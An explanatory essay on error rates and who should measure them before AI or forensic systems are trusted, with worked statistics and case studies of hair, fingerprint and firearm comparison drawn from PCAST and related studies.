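# Who should measure an AI system's error rates before it is trusted in high-stakes decisions

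## What an error rate is and who can measure it

An error rate is the proportion of cases in which a method gives the wrong answer. Courts, hospitals and police forces rely every day on methods that make errors, whether or not anyone has measured how often. A fingerprint examiner tells a jury that two prints came from the same finger, and a hospital program alerts a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Whose error rate should count before an institution relies on such a system? The developer, the organisation that built it, usually has a figure. The deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions, may have a different figure or none, and an outsider may get a third.

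For decades, examiners in American crime laboratories vouched for their own accuracy. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the field and concluded that the validity of most methods for matching evidence such as prints, bullets and hairs had "historically been assumed rather than established", with simple DNA analysis the main exception. Self-assessment is also the norm for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it catalogued provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some offer a choice).

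### Two error rates and the share of alerts that are wrong

Counting errors requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to a test item, known independently of the person or system under test. A researcher has ground truth when both fingerprints in a comparison were taken from the same volunteer. An examiner working a real case almost never has it, and a conviction doesn't supply it, because the examiner's testimony may have contributed to the verdict. This is why PCAST insisted that error rates cannot come from casework, however much an examiner has done.

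When the ground truth is known, errors can be divided into false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of cases wrongly called positive among those where the true answer is "no match" or "not present". The false negative rate is the share wrongly called negative among those where the true answer is "match" or "present". Many studies instead report sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate. A stricter rule for declaring a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Forensic examiners can also answer "inconclusive", meaning that the evidence supports neither a match nor an exclusion, and they and their critics disagree about how to count these answers.

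A person who receives an alert cannot tell from either rate how likely it is to be wrong. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are true targets. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 10 are true targets. It detects 90% of targets and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

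The system raises about 109 alerts, and about 100 of them are mistaken. So 92% of the alerts are wrong, even though the system's false positive rate is 1%. Both numbers are correct, but they have different denominators. The 1% is a fraction of the 9,990 people who are not targets, and the 92% is a fraction of the 109 alerts.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the crowd are targets, the same system raises 900 correct alerts and 90 wrong ones, and the share of alerts that are wrong drops to 9%. A developer who tests on equal numbers of targets and non-targets will find that only about 1% of alerts are wrong, and can publish that figure in good faith. A deployer whose targets are rare will see a much higher share of wrong alerts.

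PCAST expressed the same arithmetic as a formula. The share of positives that are right is B / (B + R), where B is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (here 90 / 1 = 90) and R is the number of non-targets for every target. With R = 999, as in the table, the share is about 8%. PCAST noted that some statisticians would set R at 1 when an examiner compares a single suspect and at 100,000 when the suspect was found by searching 100,000 records. With R = 100,000, more than 99.9% of the system's matches would be wrong. PCAST also wrote that a reliable forensic method should have a false positive rate well under 5%, a standard this system would meet with its rate of 1%.

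Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide when targets are rare. A program that never raised an alert would be correct for 9,990 of the 10,000 people, so it would be 99.9% accurate without finding a single target.

### What a clean record proves

Developers and laboratories sometimes report no errors on a test, but the system's error rate may still be above zero. A system with a 1% error rate will get through a hundred test items without a mistake about 37% of the time.

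The useful question is how high the true rate could be and still leave a clean record reasonably likely. Write p for the chance of an error on one item and n for the number of items. The chance of no errors in n items is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. By convention statisticians stop at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

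Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit p is about 3/n. That is about 3% with no errors in 100 items, and about 0.3% with no errors in 1,000.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article aimed particularly at surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling an operation safe because nobody has yet been harmed. The rule is only approximate for very small tests. For 10 items with no errors, it gives a limit of 30%, while PCAST's exact calculation gives 26%. The limit means that if the true error rate were any higher, a test of that size would come out with no errors less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

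The rule also shows how much testing is needed to support a claim of a very low error rate. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) describes a survey that asked people how often forensic examiners err. The median guesses ran from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Supporting even the document examination figure would take about 300,000 test items without a single error.

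All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running it ten times on each of ten images provides only ten independent trials, so the upper limit is 26% rather than the 3% for 100 trials. Milder forms of dependence are common, such as when a test includes several photographs of one person or a long run of comparisons by one unusually good examiner. The test items also have to resemble the real work. A perfect score on crisp, complete fingerprints is little evidence of accuracy on smudged partial ones.

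### Kinds of test

A validation study measures how often a method gives the right answer under stated conditions. PCAST wanted these studies to use many examiners and realistic samples, fix the analysis in advance, and hide the correct answers from examiners and everyone they deal with. It also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the studies, and separate groups to repeat them. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST accepted only black-box studies, which compare examiners' final answers with the known correct answers without examining how the examiners reached them. Practitioners objected. According to Koehler, the FBI accused PCAST of making up its own criteria for validity, and the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors called PCAST's definition of a rigorous black-box study "arbitrary".

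A proficiency test has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a particular examiner, laboratory or installed system performs adequately. A sound method can still fail in a laboratory that swaps two samples. PCAST noted that in DNA work, human and technical failures may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. But a pass shows only that the examiner can do what was on the test, and commercial pressure keeps tests easy. The president of the leading American testing firm told a federal commission in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." For this and other reasons, a proficiency score is a poor substitute for a method's error rate.

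Monitoring in use means following a system after it goes live, through logs, complaints and incident reports. It has the realism that the other tests lack, but little ground truth. Staff notice an alert that leads nowhere, but nobody may ever notice a case the system missed, so monitoring tends to undercount false negatives. It is still necessary because, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out, one-off checks go out of date as systems change. The paper proposes tying every finding to a specific version in a specific setting.

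A test of people can be open, meaning they know they are being tested, or blind, meaning the test item looks like ordinary work. The US Transportation Security Administration runs blind tests by sending weapons through airport checkpoints in ordinary luggage. People behave differently when they know someone is checking, so PCAST concluded that open tests probably make examiners look more accurate than they are and that juries should be told so. It did not insist on blind tests in 2016, because nobody had yet worked out how to run them widely. A simple classifier can't change its behaviour in response to being tested, but its developer can tune it beforehand on the items that will appear in the test, and the staff who respond to its alerts can take more care than usual.

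### Who can measure, and what each stands to gain

The developer has the most access to the system itself, including what Kalkar and colleagues call upstream information: training data, design choices, version history, and error figures from before release. It can also fix the errors it finds. But a low error rate helps it sell the system. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares a developer that grades its own product to a company auditing its own accounts, and adds that regulators rarely have the expertise to do the job instead. The paper proposes its own evaluation method to fill that gap, so its argument also promotes that method. Kalkar and colleagues are less strict and accept that a developer's internal tests are sometimes enough, depending on the risk of the particular use.

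A developer usually can't see how its system performs once another organization is using it. The deployer can, because it holds the logs, complaints and outcomes. It is therefore well placed to work out the base rate among its own patients or suspects, and from that the share of alerts that are wrong. Kalkar and colleagues write that often nobody collects this information. The deployer also has mixed interests. Every false alarm takes up its staff's time, but it chose the system and has to defend the decisions it made with it. It may depend on the developer even for its own records. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside firm to answer data requests about its algorithm, and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely data.

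A crime laboratory is both practitioner and deployer, so it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its examiners are the instrument, and it issues the results of their comparisons. A hospital can blame the vendor and cancel the contract if an alert it bought proves unreliable, but a laboratory that finds its fingerprint unit unreliable has found fault with its own staff and cast doubt on its past cases. Many American laboratories also answer to the police or prosecutors. In a 2009 report, the National Research Council urged governments to end this arrangement. Accreditation didn't reliably catch problems either. PCAST cited one estimate that at least fifty major laboratories reported fraud, failed proficiency tests or similar problems between 2005 and 2011, and 28 of them had national accreditation.

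A paid contractor brings skill and, under a good contract, inside access, but it also wants the next contract. Developers who commission evaluations tend to control the terms, and a contractor who sees only what the client chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from an earlier study. Who pays matters less than who designs the test, who holds the data and who can publish a bad result. Drug companies pay for clinical trials of their own drugs, but, as PCAST pointed out, independent researchers carry them out.

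A third party that doesn't build, sell or use the system, and has no stake in the result, avoids most of these conflicts, but third parties tend to have the least access to the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators of the leading AI models can only send inputs and read outputs, and that they depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an independent evaluator as one that is free from the developer's influence and is also able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models.

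Outsiders can find flaws that insiders miss. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially where people use a system in ways its developer never planned for. But an outsider who doesn't know the work can build an unrealistic test, so the laboratory directors had a fair point when they told PCAST that practitioners should help design the studies. Practitioners can do that and still leave the scoring to someone else.

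In 1993, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges must check the reliability of scientific testimony before a jury hears it, and listed a method's "known or potential" error rate among the things to consider. *Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023) now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. The committee that amended the rule advised judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. A draft Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence.

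## Hair and fingerprint comparison: accuracy claimed from experience, then measured

American courts had heard testimony from hair and fingerprint examiners for decades when the Supreme Court, in *Daubert*, told judges to consider a method's error rate. Examiners could point to long careers and thousands of cases, but no one had measured how often they were right.

### What examiners compared

A hair examiner uses a comparison microscope to view a hair from the crime scene and a hair from a known person side by side, looking for differences in colour and other visible features. *Current Status of Microscopical Hair Comparisons* (Rowe, 2001) reported that the technology had not changed much in decades.

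A fingerprint examiner starts with a latent print, the mark a finger leaves by accident on something like a door or a plastic bag. It is often smudged or incomplete. The examiner compares it with an exemplar, a clean print that police take on purpose. Most examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V. They analyse the latent print to decide whether it shows enough detail to use, compare it with the exemplar, and evaluate the pair as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. A second examiner may then verify the conclusion. Ulery, Hicklin and Buscaglia (2012) explain in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that examiners use their expertise, not a numerical standard, to decide how much detail is enough. Some want eight or twelve matching features before they declare an identification, and others set no number.

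People get better at judgements like these if they find out which of their answers were wrong. A radiologist who reports a tumour will often hear what the surgeon found, but a hair or fingerprint examiner rarely gets such feedback, because in casework the true source of the evidence isn't known. PCAST accepted that many examiners honestly believe they judge accurately.

Forensic examiners' beliefs about error rates vary a great deal. In a survey of 183 examiners by Murrie and colleagues, described in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, some answered that a false positive was impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence as high as one in two. When the researchers asked where the estimates came from, 79% could not cite a source.

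### Hair comparison checked against DNA

Hair examiners did have some research to cite. In a 1974 study, an examiner named Gaudette compared hairs from 100 people, 370,230 pairs in all, and found only nine pairs that he could not tell apart, or fewer than 1 in 40,000. But every pair came from two different people, so calling them all different without looking would have given a perfect score. Gaudette also knew that no pair came from the same person, which gave him good reason to keep looking until he found a difference.

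Two researchers at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police tried a similar design in 1990 with two examiners, and also included 15 pairs of hairs from the same head, which should have matched. Both examiners got only two of these pairs right. Gaudette had run a more realistic test in 1978. He gave each of three trainees a hair and asked them to find its match among 100 hairs from 100 people. They reported six matches, and three were wrong.

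A much better check came from inside the FBI. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hair examinations on material that the FBI Laboratory received between 1996 and 2000. They compared the microscope results with mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and can often be recovered from a hair without a root. The examiners had reported 80 microscopic associations, and in nine of them (11%) the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

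The examiners were working on real cases, so they had not taken extra care for a test. The 11% may be too low, because some of the other 71 associations could also have been wrong. Matching mitochondrial DNA does not prove that two hairs came from one person, since relatives on the mother's side share it and unrelated people sometimes do.

The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which is comparable to the share of alerts that are wrong. It is not a false positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of different-source hairs that examiners correctly excluded, which the study did not provide. The Justice Department later made this point in the method's defence. PCAST agreed with the arithmetic but replied that the share of declared matches that are wrong in real casework was far more important. That share is also closer to what a juror wants to know.

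The result is also hard to reconcile with the older research. If hairs from different people looked alike only once in 40,000 comparisons, nine false matches would require about 360,000 such comparisons, but the FBI's sample contained only 170 examinations.

Defenders of hair comparison also argued that the examiners had made no error. Two hairs can look the same under a microscope and still come from different people, just as two people can share a blood type. The Justice Department called this a limitation of the science. That may well be fair to the examiners, who could have followed every step correctly and been misled by a coincidence. But prosecutors present a hair match as evidence against the defendant, so a false match does an innocent person the same harm whether the cause is coincidence or a careless examiner. Kirk Odom spent decades in prison for a 1981 rape after an FBI specialist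 testified that a hair on the victim's nightgown was consistent with his. DNA testing some thirty years later showed that the hair was someone else's, and a judge overturned the conviction in 2012.

Houck and Budowle read their own results more favourably, as evidence that microscopy was useful and worked well in combination with DNA. They have a point, since a microscope is a quick way to screen hairs, and *Hair Analysis*, from the trace examiners' professional society ASTEE, still recommends considering both techniques. A year before the FBI study, Rowe had gone further, arguing that courts should treat every microscopic match as provisional until DNA confirmed it. For most of the method's history, though, juries heard microscopic hair evidence without any DNA results.

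### What examiners told juries about hair

In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began a review of more than 3,000 criminal cases that involved microscopic hair comparison. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers took part. The reviewers read the examiners' reports and testimony but did not retest the hairs.

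By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, including 268 in which an examiner's trial testimony had helped the prosecution. Examiners made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268, or 96%, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. At least 35 of the defendants had received the death penalty, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. NACDL (2015) reported that 26 of 28 FBI examiners had given flawed testimony or submitted flawed reports. The errors may also have spread outside the FBI, because its hair examiners had trained 500 to 1,000 state and local analysts, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015).

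The reviewers counted three kinds of statement as erroneous. Some examiners stated or implied to the jury that a hair could have come from only one person. Others put a probability on the match, although nobody had the data to calculate one. Others argued from experience, citing the number of cases they had worked and the matches they had made as support for their conclusion.

The 96% in the 2015 review is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated a match, not the share of matches that were wrong, which the 2002 DNA study measured. An examiner who swore that a hair could only be the defendant's gave bad testimony even if the hair was his. Saying that two hairs looked alike, and that many other people's might too, was acceptable even if the hair belonged to a stranger. Better wording would therefore fix the testimony without changing the rate of wrong matches.

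### The claim of a zero error rate

Fingerprint examiners made an even stronger claim, that their method had an error rate of zero. A 1984 Justice Department publication, *The Science of Fingerprints*, called fingerprinting "both infallible and feasible". Examiners commonly testified that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly, and that any mistake was therefore the examiner's.

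The Department of Justice bases fingerprint identification on the plausible premise that the ridges on a finger form a unique arrangement and keep it. That premise implies that a correct comparison can never match the wrong finger, but it doesn't show that examiners compare prints correctly. A latent print is a smudged, partial impression of a finger, and the question in court is whether an examiner can tell it from a similar impression of someone else's.

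In fingerprint comparison, the method's error rate can't be separated from the examiner's, because the examiner's judgement is the method. With a DNA profile from one person, a laboratory can calculate how often two people would match by chance and check separately how often its staff mix up samples. Fingerprint comparison has no such calculation. Calling every wrong answer a human error also makes the claim of a zero error rate impossible to disprove. If an examiner wrongly matched one in ten prints that came from someone else, the method's error rate would still be counted as zero, but a defendant who had not left the print would face a one in ten risk of being falsely identified.

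A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years with one known mistake, for an error rate of 1 in 11 million. PCAST pointed out that he had assumed, without evidence, that every mistake had been discovered.

In January 2002, in *United States v. Llera Plaza*, a federal judge in Philadelphia, Louis Pollak, applied the *Daubert* factors and found that nobody had adequately tested fingerprint comparison or established its error rate. He barred examiners from telling the jury that two prints came from the same person, though they could still point out similarities. The government asked him to reconsider, and in March, after hearing more witnesses, he reversed himself. FBI examiners had nearly perfect scores on the bureau's own proficiency tests. A defence witness who had worked at Scotland Yard said those tests were much too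 easy, and Pollak took the criticism seriously. But he had seen no evidence that FBI examiners made many mistakes, and he was unwilling to keep fingerprints out of court while waiting for research.

That was a practical decision, and most judges would probably have made the same one. It also left the burden with the defence, which could hardly produce evidence of errors that nobody could notice.

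Two years later an error did come to light. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, an FBI examiner compared a latent print from the investigation with the prints of Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon, and declared a match with "100 percent certainty". A second examiner, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed it. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks as a material witness, although the Spanish police had not been able to confirm the match. The Spanish police later identified another man as the source of the print.

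Reviewers later blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already expects. The first examiner had marked seven features in the latent print. After seeing Mayfield's prints, he reinterpreted five of them in ways that fitted better. The verification step should have caught this, but it was a weak check because the second examiner already knew the first one's conclusion. The FBI later introduced blind verification, which withholds that conclusion from the second examiner, for the riskiest cases.

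In a small experiment in 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues used the Mayfield case to show how much such knowledge matters. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched in a real case five years earlier, and led them to believe that these were the prints the FBI had mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called the same prints a match, though five people are too few to estimate an error rate.

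### Two studies of fingerprint examiners

In 2009 the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review ordered by Congress. It criticized the system more than individual bad analysts. Laboratories differed widely in training and resources, the disciplines lacked common standards, and many routine methods had little published research to support them. The review was most critical of methods that compare patterns by eye, many of which had no established way of determining error rates. Some evidence had reached juries "without any meaningful scientific validation".

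The FBI Laboratory responded by running the kind of test that had been missing, a black-box study published in 2011 with Noblis, a nonprofit research contractor. The researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers, and showed about 100 pairs to each of 169 examiners. To make the different-finger pairs hard, they searched each latent print against a database holding the prints of 58 million people and picked one of the closest wrong candidates, much as a police search might.

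The examiners made six false identifications in 3,628 conclusive answers on different-finger pairs. Their false negative rate was 7.5%, about 44 times the false positive rate, and most of them wrongly excluded a true match at least once. They were evidently more careful to avoid identifying the wrong person than to avoid missing the right one. That seems a reasonable priority, although a false exclusion can also help convict an innocent person if it clears the real culprit.

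About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and Buscaglia retested 75 of the examiners. The examiners made no false identifications this time, even though the retest included four comparisons that the same examiners had falsely identified before. But about 30% of the false exclusions recurred.

The Miami-Dade police laboratory used a federal grant to run the other large study. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, recorded 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers on pairs of prints from different fingers. The test should have been easier than the FBI's, because the researchers did not search a large database for similar-looking prints. The table gives both results with upper limits calculated by PCAST, which are the same kind of limit that the rule of three gives when a test finds no errors.

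| Study | False positives / conclusive answers on different-finger pairs | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 6 / 3,628 | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| FBI and Noblis retest, 2012 | 0 / 476 | 0% | 0.63% (1 in 160) |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 / 995 | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 / 960 | 0.7% (1 in 137) | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

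In the study behind the last row, Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of their 42 false positives were probably clerical errors, such as an examiner writing down the wrong finger, but they couldn't be certain. Excluding those 35 cuts the false positive rate to a sixth of its original value. PCAST gave the lower figure but objected to using it, because researchers should not decide which errors count after they have seen the results. A real laboratory might catch a clerical error before it reached court, but if it missed one, the person wrongly identified would be in the same trouble as if the examiner had misread the ridges.

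The Justice Department argued that verification would make errors much rarer than either study suggested. It proposed multiplying the rates, so that if one examiner errs once in 604 comparisons, two examiners would both err about once in 365,000. That holds only if their mistakes are independent. But a print that is hard for one examiner may well be hard for another, and in Mayfield's case the second examiner agreed with the first. The FBI study offered some support for verification. Five of its six false positives occurred on pairs that a large majority of examiners had correctly excluded, so blind checking would probably have caught those five. No one had measured how much it would lower the overall error rate.

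Both studies came from organisations that do fingerprint work, and the examiners in both knew they were being tested. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that examiners may be more reluctant to declare a match when they know this, which would make false positives look rarer than they are. Real cases also expose examiners to details about the suspect that could sway them. The FBI, however, had an interest in a flattering result and still published one that contradicted its own claim of infallibility.

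Even allowing for all this, fingerprints did far better than hair. The FBI study found a detection rate of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 0.17%. At those rates, about 2 in every 1,000 identifications would be wrong if same-finger and different-finger pairs were equally common, and about 2% would be wrong with ten different-finger pairs for each same-finger pair. With Miami-Dade's false positive rate of 4.2%, the same detection rate and equal numbers of pairs, about 4% would be wrong. In the FBI's hair cases, the share of wrong identifications was at least 11%. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the base rate in the hair cases, but on these numbers a fingerprint identification is strong evidence, though much weaker than "infallible" implies.

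### PCAST's standard and the replies to it

In 2015, President Obama asked PCAST what more could be done to make forensic evidence scientifically sound. Its report a year later distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gives the same answer twice), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably, has actually done so, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. The 11% of hair matches that were wrong are a problem of foundational validity, while the overstated testimony is a failure of validity as applied.

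PCAST found that fingerprint comparison had foundational validity, but that its false positive rate was "substantial" and probably higher than jurors expected. It wanted juries to hear both upper limits on that rate, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It did not fully review hair comparison, but it examined a paper the Justice Department had just issued in support of the method and found that none of the studies cited there established that the method was valid.

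That paper was also PCAST's best evidence that people without a stake should do such reviews. The paper cited the 2002 FBI study for the roughly 88% of microscopic matches that DNA had also supported, but left out the 11% that DNA had contradicted. It reported that one of Gaudette's trainees made one wrong match, but the trainee had first made three and dropped some after talking to colleagues. PCAST did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but observed that the department was in a difficult position because defence lawyers could use any criticism it made of a forensic method to challenge past convictions. PCAST wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency that does no casework, to evaluate forensic methods instead.

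The FBI's *Comments on President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* came out on 20 September 2016, the same day as PCAST's report. The bureau agreed that forensic science needed more research, but said that PCAST had not explained how many studies would be enough and had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. It also objected to PCAST's reliance on proficiency testing to show that an examiner can apply a method, citing the 2009 report. The passage it quoted gives the objection little support, because it recommends blind proficiency tests as a measure of "a worker's accuracy" and not of a method's error rate, which is close to PCAST's own position.

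Prosecutors were angrier, and the National District Attorneys Association (2016) argued that PCAST lacked the independence it demanded of others. Eric Lander, who co-chaired the council and led the working group, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, and the group included no forensic scientists. The association also argued that pattern comparison counts as technical or specialised knowledge, for which the law does not require scientific validity, and that PCAST had not applied its own criteria to the fingerprint studies it accepted.

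Lander's board seat was a real conflict by the standard PCAST had set for others. It matters less for the fingerprint error rates, because the counts came from the FBI and a police department. The prosecutors were also right that PCAST had been lenient with fingerprints. Its criteria called for independent studies that agreed with one another, but it had only two, both by practitioners, and their upper limits on the error rate differed by a factor of 17. The argument about technical knowledge is for judges to settle, but jurors need to know how often fingerprint comparison is wrong, whatever the law calls it.

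PCAST then invited its critics to send any studies it had missed. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 organisations and individuals had replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department, whose objection had prompted the invitation, said in late December that it had no additional studies to offer. Many respondents thought that training, experience and professional standards could establish a method's validity without a direct test, but none explained how. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared examiners to doctors, who often rely on judgement when treating patients. PCAST answered that doctors, unlike experts testifying against a defendant, act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit.

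PCAST did concede one point to the same committee, which worried that black-box studies would use up money needed to make fingerprint comparison less subjective. PCAST agreed that, for a method already tested, the money was now better spent on reducing subjectivity.

Hair examiners had no equivalent body of testing. Their standards committee conceded that the error rate was "not currently known" but denied that this made the discipline less scientific. PCAST saw the missing error rate as the problem. Hair comparison has continued anyway. In a survey of 58 hair examiners from nine countries, only two said they no longer received hair evidence.

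Quigley-McBride and Blackall count only one further black-box fingerprint study of the kind PCAST wanted since then. They put false positives generally below 1% under good conditions, but cite other tests with rates above 18% and note that much of the data comes from the same FBI and Noblis partnership. They think PCAST was wrong to call the method foundationally valid, because ACE-V leaves so much to the individual examiner's judgment that there is no single method to validate. An examiner who quotes the 1 in 604 figure in court is quoting the combined results of 169 other examiners, some of whom may need much more or much less evidence to call two prints a match.

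## Firearm comparison: how "inconclusive" answers change the error rate

The fingerprint error rates from the FBI and Miami-Dade studies leave out every pair that an examiner called inconclusive. Firearm examiners give that answer often. In one study, they gave it for about two-thirds of the bullets from different guns. With so many inconclusive answers, the error rate can range from under 1% to over 60%, depending on how a researcher counts them.

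### The comparison and the permitted answers

Most gun barrels have spiral grooves, called rifling, which spin the bullet and scratch its surface. The firing pin and the metal around it leave marks on the cartridge case, the shell that held the bullet and powder. An examiner first checks the class characteristics, which all guns of one design share, such as the calibre and the number and width of the grooves. If these differ, the bullet came from another gun. If they agree, the examiner uses a comparison microscope to look at the individual characteristics, fine marks that come from manufacture and wear. Firearm examiners hold that these marks are unique to each gun.

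The examiner can then report an identification, an exclusion (firearm examiners say "elimination") or an inconclusive. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body, says that an identification needs more agreement than marks from two different guns can show, but sets no numerical threshold. It also divides inconclusives into three grades, depending on whether the marks lean towards an identification, towards an exclusion, or neither way.

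"Inconclusive" is often the right answer in casework. A bullet that has hit a wall may keep too few marks to support any conclusion, and a guess could help convict an innocent person. Some laboratories forbid exclusions when the class characteristics agree, because dirt, wear or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks. An examiner there who compares bullets from two pistols of the same model cannot report the correct exclusion, however different the marks look.

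In a test, the researchers know which gun fired each bullet, so the true answer is always yes or no. An answer of "inconclusive" asserts neither, so it can't contradict the truth, and an examiner who gave it every time would finish with no errors. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical methods, one that identifies all 100 true matches and another that identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. If only definite answers count, both methods are 100% accurate. Whoever scores the test has to decide how to count the 99 inconclusive answers, and the same problem arises when an AI system declines to answer.

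### Three error rates from one test

In October 2023, Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), which sells proficiency tests to crime laboratories, released firearms test 23-5262. Each kit contained three bullets from a suspect's pistol and four "crime scene" bullets, none of which came from that pistol. One was easy because it came from a gun with a different type of rifling, and 275 of 279 participants excluded it. The other three came from a single pistol with the same class characteristics as the suspect's.

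AFTE (2024) reproduced the company's counts in a report on the test. On the three hard bullets, 280 participants gave 840 answers: 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 inconclusives.

| What counts as an error | Out of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | All answers | 161 / 840 | 19% |
| False matches | Definite answers | 161 / 433 | 37% |
| False matches and inconclusives | All answers | 568 / 840 | 68% |

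The 19% is the false positive rate in its usual sense, so it measures the risk of a false match for a suspect whose gun was not involved. It does not show whether examiners can clear that suspect, because the rate would still have been 19% if all 272 correct exclusions had been inconclusive.

The 37% is the share of examiners' definite answers that were wrong when the bullet came from another gun. PCAST calculated its fingerprint error rates the same way, so this is the figure to compare with them. It leaves out the comparisons examiners felt least sure about. It is also easy to mistake for the chance that a reported match is wrong, which was 100% in this test because the kit contained no true matches.

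The 68% is how often examiners failed to clear a gun that had not fired the bullet, which matters to an innocent suspect. But using it as an error rate counts an examiner who admitted to being unsure the same as one who named the wrong gun.

All three rates also make the test look larger than it was. Only 61 participants made the 161 false matches, about 2.6 each on average, and the three hard bullets came from the same pistol. An examiner who misread that pistol's marks could have that one mistake counted three times.

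### What the larger studies found

Until 2014, most firearms studies used kits in which every questioned bullet or cartridge case had a match, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest candidate. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) instead gave each examiner 15 separate comparisons, some without a match. The study took place at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, with funding from the Defense Department, and 218 examiners returned answers.

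In a study by Baldwin and colleagues, when the cartridge cases came from different guns, about 1% of the answers were false matches, 65% were exclusions and 34% were inconclusive. Baldwin and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 1.01%, including the inconclusive answers in the denominator but not counting them as errors. PCAST left them out and got 1.5%, or 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46. Counting the inconclusive answers as errors gives 35%. In 2016 PCAST considered this the only properly designed study of firearm comparison, and did not think one study was enough to call the method valid.

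Two more large studies followed. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons*, tested 173 examiners in a second Ames study, this time with the FBI as a partner. They deliberately chose guns and ammunition that leave marks that are difficult to compare. Guyll and colleagues, a team of university psychologists, sent cartridge cases from 28 used pistols to 228 examiners. The table covers only comparisons between different guns, so every reported match is false.

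| Study | False matches / exclusions / inconclusives | False matches among all answers | False matches among definite answers | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 1% / 65% / 34% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 20 / 961 / 1,861 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 / 1,375 / 1,434 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
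| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 / 572 / 323 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36% |

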